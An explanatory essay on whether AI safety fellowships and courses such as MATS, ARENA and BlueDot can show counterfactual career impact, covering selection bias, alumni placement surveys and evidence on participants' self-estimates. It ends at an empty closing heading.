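# Whether AI safety talent programmes can show counterfactual impact without comparison groups, rejected-applicant follow-up or randomisation

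## What the programmes do and what counterfactual impact means

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Organisations run talent programmes, which include fellowships, bootcamps, courses and mentoring schemes, to bring newcomers into the field or help people already in it advance. Many publish a placement rate, the share of alumni working in AI safety at a stated time after the programme, and these rates are often high. It is harder to tell how many of those alumni work in AI safety because of the programme, since people who apply may well have been heading into the field already.

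### Kinds of programme

Research fellowships are the most intensive kind of programme. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), based mainly in Berkeley and London, places about 120 fellows per cohort with about 100 mentors from AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits. Fellows work full time on a research project for ten to twelve weeks. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, a page on an early cohort that also gives details for autumn 2026, mentors give each fellow at least an hour a week. Promising fellows can apply for six more months of funding. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Mentors rank candidates at the end of the selection process.

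Bootcamps teach skills over days or weeks. ARENA runs a five-week programme in London on the machine-learning engineering needed for technical safety research. Its eighth round, in May and June 2026, drew 571 applications, and 26 people finished. Applicants take a coding test and then an interview. ARENA selects mainly on technical aptitude and on how likely the applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. ML4Good runs a free eight-day residential bootcamp with a technical track and a governance track. For its summer 2026 camps, ML4Good (2026) wanted people who had already taken a first step into the field, such as an introductory course or events with a university group.

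Courses reach far more people and take less of each person's time. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports over 10,000 people trained, up from 400 on its first AI safety course in 2022, and $71 million raised. Participants take the free online courses in groups. BlueDot Impact estimates that each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or spread over several.

Policy fellowships differ again because they consist of a job placement. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and pays their salaries during the placement. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces Horizon's own notice, lists base pay of $78,000 for junior fellows and $130,000 for fellows, with initial terms of six and twelve months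 respectively. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Since every fellow whom Horizon matches with a host has a policy job during the fellowship, the outcome to measure is the job they hold afterwards.

Some participants also move from one programme to another. ML4Good names a BlueDot course as a suitable first step and lists MATS among the places its alumni have gone. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants came from AI safety work or another fellowship. If someone attends three programmes before getting a job, all three can truthfully list that job among their alumni outcomes.

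### Two outcomes for each person

Saying that a programme caused someone's career means comparing what happened to that person with what would have happened to them over the same period without the programme. The second is the counterfactual outcome. Statisticians call the pair potential outcomes. Let $Y_1$ be a person's outcome with the programme and $Y_0$ the same person's outcome without it, each scored 1 if the person works in AI safety eighteen months later and 0 if not. The programme's effect on that person is $Y_1 - Y_0$, which is 1 for someone the programme brought into the field, 0 for someone whose outcome would have been the same either way, and −1 for someone the programme put off working in the field.

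ARENA accepts that a programme may leave some people less confident that AI safety work suits them, and it regards that as an equally useful result. An average effect is therefore net of anyone who decides against such work because of what they learned on the course.

We can observe only $Y_1$ for someone who attended and only $Y_0$ for someone who did not, and better record-keeping cannot change this. A participant's situation before the programme cannot stand in for $Y_0$ either, because someone who wanted to enter the field in January would probably have kept trying through the spring even without the programme.

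Records sometimes come close to showing what would have happened to a participant without the programme, though most participants have no such record. When ARENA's eighth round ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, and ARENA reports that all six had secured them before the course began. A count of placements would include these six, although the course itself cannot have got them the jobs. Mentioning their ARENA place in job applications may have helped, since ARENA sent out decisions in mid-April and teaching started in late May. The course may also have made them better at the work.

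### What a gap between groups contains

Evaluators cannot measure a programme's effect on an individual, so they compare group averages, which can mislead if the groups differed from the start. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter from the econometrics textbook by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, illustrates this with a large American health survey from 2005, in which people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, against 2.07 for the 90,049 who had not. The obvious explanation is that the patients were less healthy to begin with and would have been less healthy than the others even if they had stayed at home, so the gap does not show that hospitals make people ill.

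The chapter then makes this exact. Write $D=1$ for people who took part and $D=0$ for people who did not, and $E$ for an average. The gap that anyone can observe is the average of $Y_1$ among participants minus the average of $Y_0$ among the others. Subtract and add back the participants' average $Y_0$, and the gap splits in two:

$$E[Y_1 \mid D=1] - E[Y_0 \mid D=0] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid D=1]}_{\text{effect on participants}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid D=1] - E[Y_0 \mid D=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

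In his slides on the same example, Pischke explains that the difference in average outcomes between participants and non-participants is the average causal effect plus selection bias. The effect on participants is the average difference between their actual outcomes and their counterfactual ones. Selection bias is the difference that would exist between the two groups even if the programme did nothing. This split is true by definition, so it holds for any programme and any group of non-participants.

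Selection bias makes hospital treatment look worse than it is, but it will usually exaggerate a talent programme's impact, because admissions staff look for skill and commitment to AI safety, traits that lead people into the field without help. If a programme gets better at spotting applicants who would enter AI safety anyway, its placement rate and its selection bias will both rise, even if its teaching never changes.

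### A worked example

A hypothetical programme admits 100 of its 1,000 applicants and rejects the other 900. Eighteen months later, 80 of the participants work in AI safety, as do 270 (30%) of the rejected applicants. Of those 80 participants, 60 would have worked in AI safety without the programme. The 20 participants who work elsewhere would also have done so without it.

| | 100 admitted | 900 rejected |
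|---|---|---|
| Work in AI safety with the programme | 80 (80%) | cannot be seen |
| Work in AI safety without the programme | 60 (60%), cannot be seen | 270 (30%) |

The groups differ by 50 percentage points (80 minus 30). The effect on participants accounts for 20 of those points (80 minus 60), and selection bias accounts for the other 30 (60 minus 30).

So the same cohort yields a placement rate of 80%, a gap of 50 points and an effect of 20 points. The choice among these figures matters to funders. If the programme cost $2 million, that is $25,000 for each alumnus working in the field and $100,000 for each one who is there because of the programme.

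The programme's effect depends on how many participants would have worked in AI safety anyway, and no one can observe that 60. The programme can look up the 80 and, with some effort, the 270, but both figures would be the same whatever that number was. If it were 30, the whole 50-point gap would be the programme's effect, and if it were 80, the programme would have had no effect. Choosing different non-participants doesn't solve this by itself. If the programme compared its alumni with software engineers in general, of whom perhaps 1% work in AI safety, the gap would grow to 79 points, but the effect would still be 20 and selection bias would account for the other 59. Members of a good comparison group would have done about as well as the participants if neither group had attended.

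Under random admission, a lottery decides which eligible applicants are offered a place. Winners and losers would therefore have had the same outcomes on average without the programme. This makes the selection term zero apart from chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow, so the remaining difference in outcomes between the groups is the effect.

### Without the programme, but with everything else

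The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to a person without the programme, which can include getting help elsewhere. Rejected applicants often keep trying to enter the field. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 applicants in the summer 2026 round, about 26% of the total, said they had applied to MATS before. Others presumably try a different fellowship or study alone. In the worked example, some of the 270 rejected applicants who reached the field could have got there through a rival programme, and some of the 60 would have too.

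The 20-point effect is therefore the effect of this programme in a world where the others exist. That is the right figure for a funder deciding whether to keep one programme going, but it would mislead someone asking whether the field needs talent programmes at all. If two fellowships could each replace the other, both might show small effects even though the field would lose many people if both closed.

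### Different claims of impact

"Impact" covers several claims, and the example has dealt with only one outcome at one date. The strongest claim is conversion, meaning that the participant would never have entered AI safety without the programme. A difference at eighteen months cannot establish this, because the 20 extra people in the example might all have entered the field within three years anyway. A second count at that point would then find no effect.

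In that case the programme achieved acceleration, meaning it brought forward a career move that would have happened anyway. This is valuable, and perhaps very valuable in a field whose members think the next few years matter most, but it adds less work than recruiting people who would never have entered the field. If twenty people each start a year early, the programme adds 20 years of work, compared with 200 if they would otherwise have spent ten-year careers elsewhere. To distinguish these effects, an evaluator must know when participants and comparable non-participants entered the field, and follow both groups long enough for the slower one to catch up.

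A programme may also lead people to better roles or better work. This benefit can extend to the 60 who would have entered the field anyway, since they may do more useful research for having had a good mentor. A placement rate does not measure that improvement, so the evidence has to include some measure of the work itself, ideally from judges who do not know who attended. Comparing only those who got jobs can be misleading. If the 20 additional entrants are somewhat weaker researchers than the 60, the average quality of the alumni in the field could fall below that of the rejected applicants who entered it without the programme, even though the programme improved everyone it taught.

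MATS already asks its alumni about some of these things separately. In its 2024 alumni analysis, MATS reported that 10% of alumni credited the programme with bringing a publication forward by more than six months and 14% with one to six months, while 8% said it made the publication much higher in quality. When MATS asked in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé and 21 a reference from their mentor. Greater skill should improve people's work, but a résumé line or a reference can change who gets hired without changing how well anyone does the job. A funder therefore couldn't tell which of these it had paid for just from finding that alumni hold better roles.

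Founding an organisation is a rarer outcome, and its effects are more uneven. MATS said in its call for summer 2026 applicants that around 10% of its alumni had co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Cohort averages are little help in assessing events this uncommon, so the useful evidence is the history of each organisation, such as where the founders met and what each was about to do instead. A new organisation can also distort the comparison between groups. If it hires people whom the programme rejected, their jobs raise the comparison group's outcomes and make the programme look less effective, even though the programme helped to create the organisation.

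The last claim is that the programme added a person to the field. Even if it truly converted someone, that person may have taken a post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, which is displacement. Data on applicants, however complete, cannot show whether this happened, so someone has to ask the employers whom they would have hired instead.

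## What the programmes have published about their alumni

Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 AI safety talent programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind. The 17 include MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, the Horizon Fellowship and Anthropic's fellowship. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI to search for what each programme had published about its outcomes, then checked every figure against the live page.

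| What the programme publishes | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Without a response rate, a reader can't tell whether a percentage reflects most alumni or a few enthusiasts. A programme that chooses its outcome measures after seeing the results can pick the favourable ones. A cost figure that omits staff and overheads understates the cost of each placement.

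The audit covers only what programmes make public. Thomas-Walters also overgeneralises when she writes that every programme rejects a large majority of its applicants and so already has a pool of near-miss applicants to follow up. BlueDot's alignment course made 342 offers to 450 applicants in 2022, which leaves few people to follow. The main finding still looks solid, because Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the post at length and did not point to any published comparison that she had missed.

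### Headline placement rates

Some of the highest placement rates appear in recruitment posts and fundraising appeals. LASR Labs, a London programme in which small teams write research papers, tells applicants for winter 2027 that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It gave the same figure in an earlier call. Either the rate held steady as new cohorts were added, or LASR Labs did not recalculate it. "Gone on to work" could also include someone who took a safety job and left after three months.

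Thomas-Walters found no impact report behind LASR's figure or the 70% that the Talos Fellowship gives in a donation appeal. Talos's figure is lower than LASR's but more informative, because Talos states the count, 58 of 83 alumni.

She criticises BlueDot more strongly for its claim that 25% of its graduates get impactful roles within six months. BlueDot does not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain its method. It documented an older figure much better. For the 2022 alignment course, BlueDot checked the online presence of all 342 people it had admitted, surveyed them in January 2024, and compared the results with their original applications. It estimated that 18 were already working on AI safety when they were admitted, and that 123 (36%) were doing so roughly full time two years later. Of the additional 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to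 work in the field.

The other 20 had different plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. So BlueDot credits the course with bringing at most 6% of participants into AI safety, where 36% now work, although it also says the course sped up the other 85. Even the 6% is uncertain, because ChatGPT came out during those two years and the attention it drew to AI could have changed some people's plans without the course.

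MATS's own pages show how much the wording of an outcome matters. In one call for applicants, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its call for summer 2026 says "about 80% of alumni" and gives no graduation date. When MATS followed up the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension, 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Only by counting both groups, which total 83%, does the result come close to the figure MATS usually gives.

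Thomas-Walters also concludes that the best-funded organisations share the least detail. Her clearest example is AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. It is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least favourable estimate. Kidd says the camp commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had no such incentive. MATS is an exception. Kidd says it has the most money of these programmes, but Thomas-Walters counts it among the most transparent.

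### The MATS alumni surveys

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. This includes 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing independent research, which can mean a funded project or a gap between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

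A correction to the report gives a small hint about the alumni who did not reply. The published statistics show one respondent (1.4%) working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni doing capabilities work first answered the survey in September 2024, too late for MATS to include them. MATS explained that other alumni had also answered late, so adding only these two would have distorted the result. That is a fair reason, but late responders are a survey's closest substitute for non-responders, so it would be useful to know what all of them were doing.

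Thomas-Walters also points out that 30% of the alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have reached the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as its effect. She may be right, but the 30% figure is compatible with a large effect as well as with none. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, and people willing to give that up presumably expected MATS to help them a great deal.

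MATS ran a larger survey in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 responses. It gives no response rate, but its recruitment posts give a total of about 450 alumni, which would make the rate roughly 27%. MATS warns that participation was voluntary and that engaged, successful alumni were more likely to respond. MATS (2026), a wider analysis of how the programme selects its fellows, advises readers to treat the survey's results as an upper bound.

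The 2025 results are also hard to reconcile. In the table of outcomes by cohort, 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort work at an AI safety organisation, and 95% do overall. The summary below the table gives 50% to 80% or more. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI, and 94% of them as working at an AI safety organisation. Respondents may have ticked several boxes, or someone may have coded the answers wrongly. The older survey is the better source for a placement rate.

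### Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* used public profiles instead of a survey. Clay went through 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI (a governance fellowship) and ERA (a research fellowship in Cambridge). About 80% of the fellows were working in AI safety. Clay produced that figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted, and he calls it directional. He later said he had used no formal definition of AI safety work.

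The dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay estimates that a third to a half of all alumni do. One reader pointed out that Clay had found 218 MATS profiles when MATS claimed 446 alumni. People who leave the field may drop the fellowship from their profiles because it means little to their new employers, which would make the 80% figure too high. The same reader suggested that some senior safety researchers may also remove it to avoid unsolicited messages, which would make the figure too low.

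Thomas-Walters dates Clay's post to January 2024, but it must be later. Only about 157 people had finished MATS by summer 2023, so Clay could hardly have found 218 alumni a few months later, especially since Clay missed at least half of them. The post probably dates from late 2025 or early 2026.

Clay's firmest result is that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so more than one programme could count the same person's job. At ERA, 17 of 84 went on to another fellowship. Clay calls counterfactual impact the "golden egg" of this research and says several fellowship leaders have told him they want a figure for it. He has asked for collaborators to help estimate it.

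In a post from around 2023 about what its former fellows were doing, ERA told readers not to take the post as proof of impact and said that it might publish a separate in-house evaluation. Its *Alumni outcomes* page has testimonials from twelve fellows who took part between 2022 and 2025. Testimonials can describe how a programme helped someone, but they can't show how often this happens.

### Two fuller assessments

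The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp comes closest to independent evidence on any of the 17 programmes, but it also lacks a comparison group. Thomas-Walters reports that the assessment includes a warning about its headline number of new researchers, because the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety. Those who became much more active afterwards may not have needed the camp to break into research.

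ML4Good, the bootcamp organiser, was not among the 17, but the audit prompted it to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives the survey's response rate, a full cost per outcome and its caveats, and tries to extrapolate to non-respondents. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps took place. It would therefore meet three of the audit's five criteria, more than most of the programmes on the list. It has no comparison group yet and aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

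### What follows from a placement rate alone

A survey with missing responses gives a range for the true placement rate. Let $r$ be the response rate and $s$ the placement rate among respondents. The true rate is $rs$ if no non-respondents work in AI safety, and $rs + (1 - r)$ if they all do. For the 2024 MATS survey, $r$ is 0.46 and $s$ is 0.78, so the true rate is between about 36% and 90%. If only jobs and internships count, the range is 23% to 77%.

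The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, and a programme can easily narrow the range by looking up where its alumni work, which is usually public. MATS said in 2024 that it was doing this for each of its alumni. If its later figure of about 80% came from that search, the missing responses had little effect on its earlier estimate.

Tracing every alumnus would still leave the programme's effect unknown. Let $p$ be the true placement rate and $q$ the share of participants who would have been working in AI safety at the same date without the programme. The effect on participants is $p - q$. Alumni records fix $p$, but on their own they allow $q$ to be anything from 0 to 1, so

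$$p - 1 \;\le\; \text{effect on participants} \;\le\; p.$$

With a placement rate of 78%, the programme could have raised the share of its alumni working in AI safety by as much as 78 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 22. Whatever the placement rate, this range is 100 points wide and includes zero. Even a rate of 100% would show only that the programme did not keep any of them out of the field.

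| Source | Reported rate | Alumni covered | Possible true rate | Possible effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 46% | 36% to 90% | −64 to +90 |
| Clay | 80% | a third to a half | 27% to 93% | −73 to +93 |
| Talos | 70% | all, if 83 is the full number | 70% | −30 to +70 |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 36% | all | 36% | −64 to +36 |

An evaluator can narrow the range for the effect by adding assumptions. If the programme discourages nobody from AI safety work, the effect can't be negative. Records from before the programme can lower the top of the range. If the 18 people who already worked on AI safety when they joined the 2022 course would have stayed in the field anyway, then $q$ is at least 5% and the effect is at most 31 points.

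Going further means estimating $q$ itself, and the programmes that try to do so ask participants what they would have done.

### Evaluations that funders have not published

Better evidence may exist in private. In his reply to Thomas-Walters, Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never released the results. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. He added that MATS was preparing its own updated impact analysis.

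Kidd argues that such reviews can be trusted because judging these programmes takes expert knowledge of AI safety, and Coefficient Giving employs most of the people who have it. Safety researchers disagree, for example, about whether training AI systems on human ratings of their answers has made the world safer. An evaluator without that knowledge could count the alumni who found jobs but would struggle to judge which jobs were worthwhile. A funder can also ask for confidential material, such as applicants' scores and mentors' frank opinions, and it wastes its own money if it judges badly.

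But a funder can know which research is valuable without knowing what the fellows would have done without the programme. To estimate that, Coefficient Giving would need a comparison group or a well-founded guess. Another commenter objected that a grantmaker's task is to pick the best grants available, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. A funder can reasonably back a programme on a rough guess if the possible benefit is large enough. The information Coefficient Giving receives also seems uneven. In a review of its career grants, quoted by Thomas-Walters, it said that applicants varied widely in how they monitored outcomes and that it was considering a project to help set clearer standards.

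Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better than a funder's internal review. He said he would support an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell, which publishes its research on charities, though he saw an obvious conflict of interest in funding one himself. He doubted such a body could easily hire people with the right expertise, since AI safety grantmakers already struggle to recruit.

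A well-informed funder's continued support for a programme gives outside donors some evidence in its favour. That evidence is weaker if the funder's reviews rarely lead it to refuse or cut a grant. Coefficient Giving could publish its methods and main estimates, without personal details, so that donors could see whether its reviews compare fellows with anyone else.

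## Why participants' own estimates of impact are weak evidence

A self-reported counterfactual is a participant's own answer to what they would have done without the programme. These answers cost little to collect and can be used to estimate $q$, the share of participants who would have reached the field anyway. Participants know things about their plans that no evaluator could find in a public profile. But when economists have compared participants' answers with the results of randomised experiments, mostly in job training and business support, the answers have usually been a poor guide to the programme's effect.

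### What MATS asked its alumni

MATS reported that 78% of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% must be a share of those who had, or about 38 people. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers.

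MATS reported "possibly" and "probably" answers as a single figure, which hides most of the information. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance and "probably" a 75% chance. We should then expect about 10 of the 38 people to owe their publication to MATS if they all answered "possibly", and about 29 if they all answered "probably". Readers can't tell where in that range the answer lies.

Some replies are hard to interpret. When MATS asked about other achievements, one person who had organised two conferences answered that probably no version of them would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. The answers may refer to different conferences, or the respondent may have been unsure, but the reply can't be classified as either conversion or acceleration.

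A paper that began as a fellowship project would not exist without the fellowship, but its author might have written a different one. A few alumni considered what they would have done otherwise when MATS asked whether it had harmed any of their outcomes. One thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine-learning job. Another said they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this was a change for the better.

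The finding that 30% of alumni would have come without a stipend is also a self-reported counterfactual. They never faced that choice, and they answered knowing how the programme had turned out. Applicants deciding in advance would have had to weigh months without pay against a benefit they could only guess at, so fewer than 30% might have come.

### Three American experiments

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared participants' own assessments of impact with measured effects in three American employment and welfare programmes. They found essentially no relationship in two programmes and a modest one in the third. They also found that hardly anyone had tested such assessments before, although evaluators use them widely.

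The largest of the three experiments concerned the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal training programme for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Smith and colleagues' 2006 paper on this experiment, researchers randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, usually giving each a two-thirds chance of a place. About 18 months later, interviewers asked those who had taken part whether the programme had "helped you get a job or perform better on the job". The table combines their answers with the measured effects of the offer, using figures from Smith, Whalley and Wilcox's 2012 slides, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*

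| Group | Said the programme helped | Effect on earnings over 18 months (standard error) | Effect on having any job in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 63% | +$538 ($379) | +3 points |
| Women | 65% | +$751 ($236) | +3 points |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 ($463) | +1 point |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 ($295) | +4 points |

Young people were the most positive about the programme, yet its estimated effect on earnings was about zero for young women and negative for young men. Women over the youth age limit were the only group with a clear gain in earnings, and they were less positive than either youth group. Four groups are too few to support a firm conclusion, and young women did have the largest estimated effect on employment. But that effect was 4 percentage points, while 72% of young women said the programme had helped.

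Smith and colleagues therefore compared people within each group. They used the experiment to predict how much each person had gained, given their characteristics, and tested whether people with larger predicted gains were more likely to say that the programme had helped. They ran 64 tests, covering the four groups, eight measures of earnings or employment and two sets of characteristics. Seven results were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance alone would produce, and in four of those seven, people with larger predicted gains were less likely to say that the programme had helped.

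They also tried a method that assumes training leaves everyone's rank in the earnings distribution unchanged, so someone at the 40th percentile with training would also have been there without it. On that assumption, women's answers tracked the effects closely, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was only 0.08 for men, and it was negative for both youth groups (−0.45 and −0.42). A programme with only its own survey could not tell whether its alumni's answers tracked its effects as closely as the women's did.

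In the National Supported Work Demonstration, a more intensive scheme for people such as school dropouts and former prisoners, interviewers asked whether the programme had prepared participants for a regular job. Again, the answers had no consistent relationship with the programme's effects.

The exception was Jobs First, a Connecticut welfare programme that limited how long people could claim benefits and let them keep more of what they earned. Interviewers asked participants how far they agreed that, because of the time limit, they "went to work sooner" than they would have. Smith and colleagues found a modest positive relationship between these answers and the measured effects, particularly among older participants. They suspect the wording helped because it asks about a single outcome that respondents partly control. But the programme and its participants also differed from the others,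 so we can't tell from this one case which difference mattered.

Only one of the three wordings worked at all, the one about going to work sooner, and MATS's questions about publishing sooner resemble it because they also ask about acceleration. However, a welfare recipient can start looking for work earlier, whereas a fellow has no control over when an AI safety organisation will have a vacancy.

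### When participants give numbers

A yes or a no cannot be compared directly with a measured effect, so some economists have asked participants to put numbers on what would have happened to them. Let $\hat{Y}_0$ be a participant's guess at their own counterfactual outcome. An evaluator who uses the guess in place of the truth gets

$$Y_1 - \hat{Y}_0 = (Y_1 - Y_0) + (Y_0 - \hat{Y}_0).$$

The last term is the error in the participant's estimate. In the earlier worked example, 80 of the 100 participants work in AI safety and 60 would have done so anyway. If participants' estimates imply that only 40 would have, the programme's effect appears to be 40 percentage points instead of 20. If their estimates imply 85, the programme appears to have kept people out of the field.

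In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?* (2016; journal version 2018), McKenzie surveyed entrants to a business-plan competition in Nigeria that was also run as an experiment. Winners received an average of $50,000 each. Three years after they applied, he asked winners to estimate their chance of running a firm, their number of employees and their monthly sales if they had lost, and he asked losers the same questions about winning. Winners thought they would have been doing worse than the losers really were, so they overestimated how much the prize had helped.

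The losers also overestimated the effect of winning. Their estimates of how much it would have made their firms grow were far too high, but they guessed fairly accurately how much it would have raised their chance of running a firm. McKenzie notes that this second effect may have been close to its maximum, which would leave little room to exaggerate. The answers also did not correctly identify which groups of entrants had gained most from winning, so organisers could not have used them to decide whom to help in future.

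Describing this research for the World Bank's *What's New in Measuring Subjective Expectations?*, McKenzie writes that expectations do not seem able to replace a control group where businesses are changing rapidly. The same worry applies to AI safety. The first MATS cohort ended before ChatGPT came out, and MATS surveyed the cohort's members in 2024. To say what they would have been doing without MATS, the members had to imagine looking for work in a field that had since grown and changed a great deal.

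*A Firm of One's Own* (Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with women aged 18 and 19 in three poor Nairobi neighbourhoods. Some were offered training, start-up capital and mentoring to run a small franchise, some were offered a $239 cash grant, and some were offered neither. Between 14 and 22 months afterwards, the franchise programme had raised the share who were self-employed by about 12 percentage points. But the women overestimated their chances of being self-employed without the programme by so much that their estimates implied it had reduced self-employment.

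The same women's estimates about other people were, on average, close to the measured effects. The researchers asked them how many of 100 similar women who had applied to the programme and got in were running a business, and how many of 100 who had applied and not got in. The average difference between the two answers was 12.3 for the franchise programme, where the measured effect was 11.9 percentage points, and 10.6 for the cash grant, where it was 12.9.

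Asking both questions allowed some errors to cancel out. The women thought self-employment was more common than it was, both with the programme and without it. If they overestimate both rates by the same amount $b$, subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$(p + b) - (q + b) = p - q.$$

The questions covered only self-employment and paid work, and the women were less accurate about the cash grant's effect on paid work. They also had the advantage of living in neighbourhoods where they could see who had opened a stall or a salon, whereas an AI safety fellow in London may not know what happened to the people MATS turned down.

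The Nigerian winners' estimates overstated their programme's effect, while the Nairobi women's understated theirs. A funder therefore cannot correct self-reported effects by cutting them all in half.

### Why the answers go wrong

Imagining an entire alternative year is hard. Smith and colleagues think many people take shortcuts, acting as what psychologists call "lay scientists", who judge cause and effect from whatever evidence or theory comes easily to mind.

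The easiest evidence for participants to use when judging a programme's impact is how things turned out for them. In the job-training experiment, Smith and colleagues found that people who were working and earning more were more likely to say the programme had helped, although their answers bore no relation to its measured effects. If the 80 successful alumni in the worked example reasoned this way, they would all credit the programme with their jobs, and 60 of them would be wrong. More participants would credit a programme that admitted stronger applicants, so the survey would have the same selection bias that the evaluator had hoped to avoid by asking people about themselves.

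People may also compare their present situation with their situation before the programme, instead of with where they would be now without it. Lam and Valencia (2019), in *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, tested whether people can keep the two comparisons apart. They asked 81 graduate students in education to rate their current research ability. They then randomly assigned some to rate what their ability had been just before they joined the university, and the others to rate what it would be now if they had never joined. The two sets of answers were virtually identical.

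It seems more likely that many students read "without the programme" as "before the programme" than that they believed they would have learned nothing about research anywhere else, since they had been in their programmes for two and a half years on average. A sample of 81 could also miss a small difference. An AI safety fellow who read "without" as "before" would credit the fellowship with everything learned since it began.

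Participants can also misremember how skilled they were at the start. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross published a test of an ineffective study-skills course. They assigned students to it at random. Afterwards, those who had taken the course rated their skills no higher than those who had not, but still said it had improved their skills. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, they now remembered their original ability as lower than they had rated it at the time, which made it seem that they had improved.

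Other biases can lead participants to underestimate a programme's impact. Brudevold-Newman and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable, may explain why participants in Nairobi guessed high when estimating how they would have done without the programme. A woman who has learned to run a business may forget that she once did not know how. People also tend to credit success to their own efforts, which would lead a successful fellow to think, perhaps wrongly, that they would have succeeded anyway.

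In the job-training experiment, the type of training participants received strongly predicted their answers. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that people assume more expensive or intensive help does more good. If fellows make the same assumption, a comparison of self-reports would favour a full-time fellowship with a stipend and a personal mentor over a 30-hour online course, even if both had the same effect.

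Gratitude can also bias answers, particularly when the programme itself is asking. In the 2024 survey, 63% of MATS alumni said they had met a research collaborator through the programme, and one called it the most significant event of their life apart from reading a well-known series of essays. People who feel this way may be reluctant to write that it made no difference to their career. Participants have also spent months on the programme, and Mueller and Gaus (2018) note in *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions* that people may exaggerate a benefit to justify the time and effort they spent.

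Taborda Burgos, Bouchot and Hansen (2026), in *The Impact Sector is Confusing Satisfaction with Impact*, give a recent example from Root Capital, the agricultural lender where they work. Root Capital sent farming advice by phone to macadamia growers in Kenya, and most of those who answered a survey said they would recommend the service. A randomised trial found no significant improvement in what the farmers knew. Only 9% of the farmers had answered the final survey, and just 6% remembered receiving any training materials. Because so few took notice of the advice, the trial could have missed real learning among a small minority, but the service did not achieve what Root Capital had intended. Trials of career programmes for animal advocates also found a gap between immediate feedback and results six months later.

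Low response rates affect alumni's estimates of what they would have done without the programme as much as they affect placement rates, because alumni who think the programme changed their lives have the most reason to reply.

Respondents can also mislead an evaluator by truthfully answering a vague question. For example, someone who already had a job lined up could fairly say that a course had helped them "perform better on the job". Counting positive answers does not measure the size of the benefits. Smith and colleagues compare a programme that benefits 20% of people by 10 units each with one that benefits 10% of people by 40 units each. The second programme has twice the average gain (4 units rather than 2) but would get half as many positive answers.

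Finally, even careful participants lack the information to judge what they would have done without the programme. People who accept a fellowship usually stop pursuing alternatives, so they never find out which other fellowships would have taken them or which employers would have replied. They may remember a few recent rejections and conclude that the field was closed to them. Rejected applicants go on to find out what else was available, so a record of their careers is more informative than a participant's guess.

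### Where self-estimates have worked

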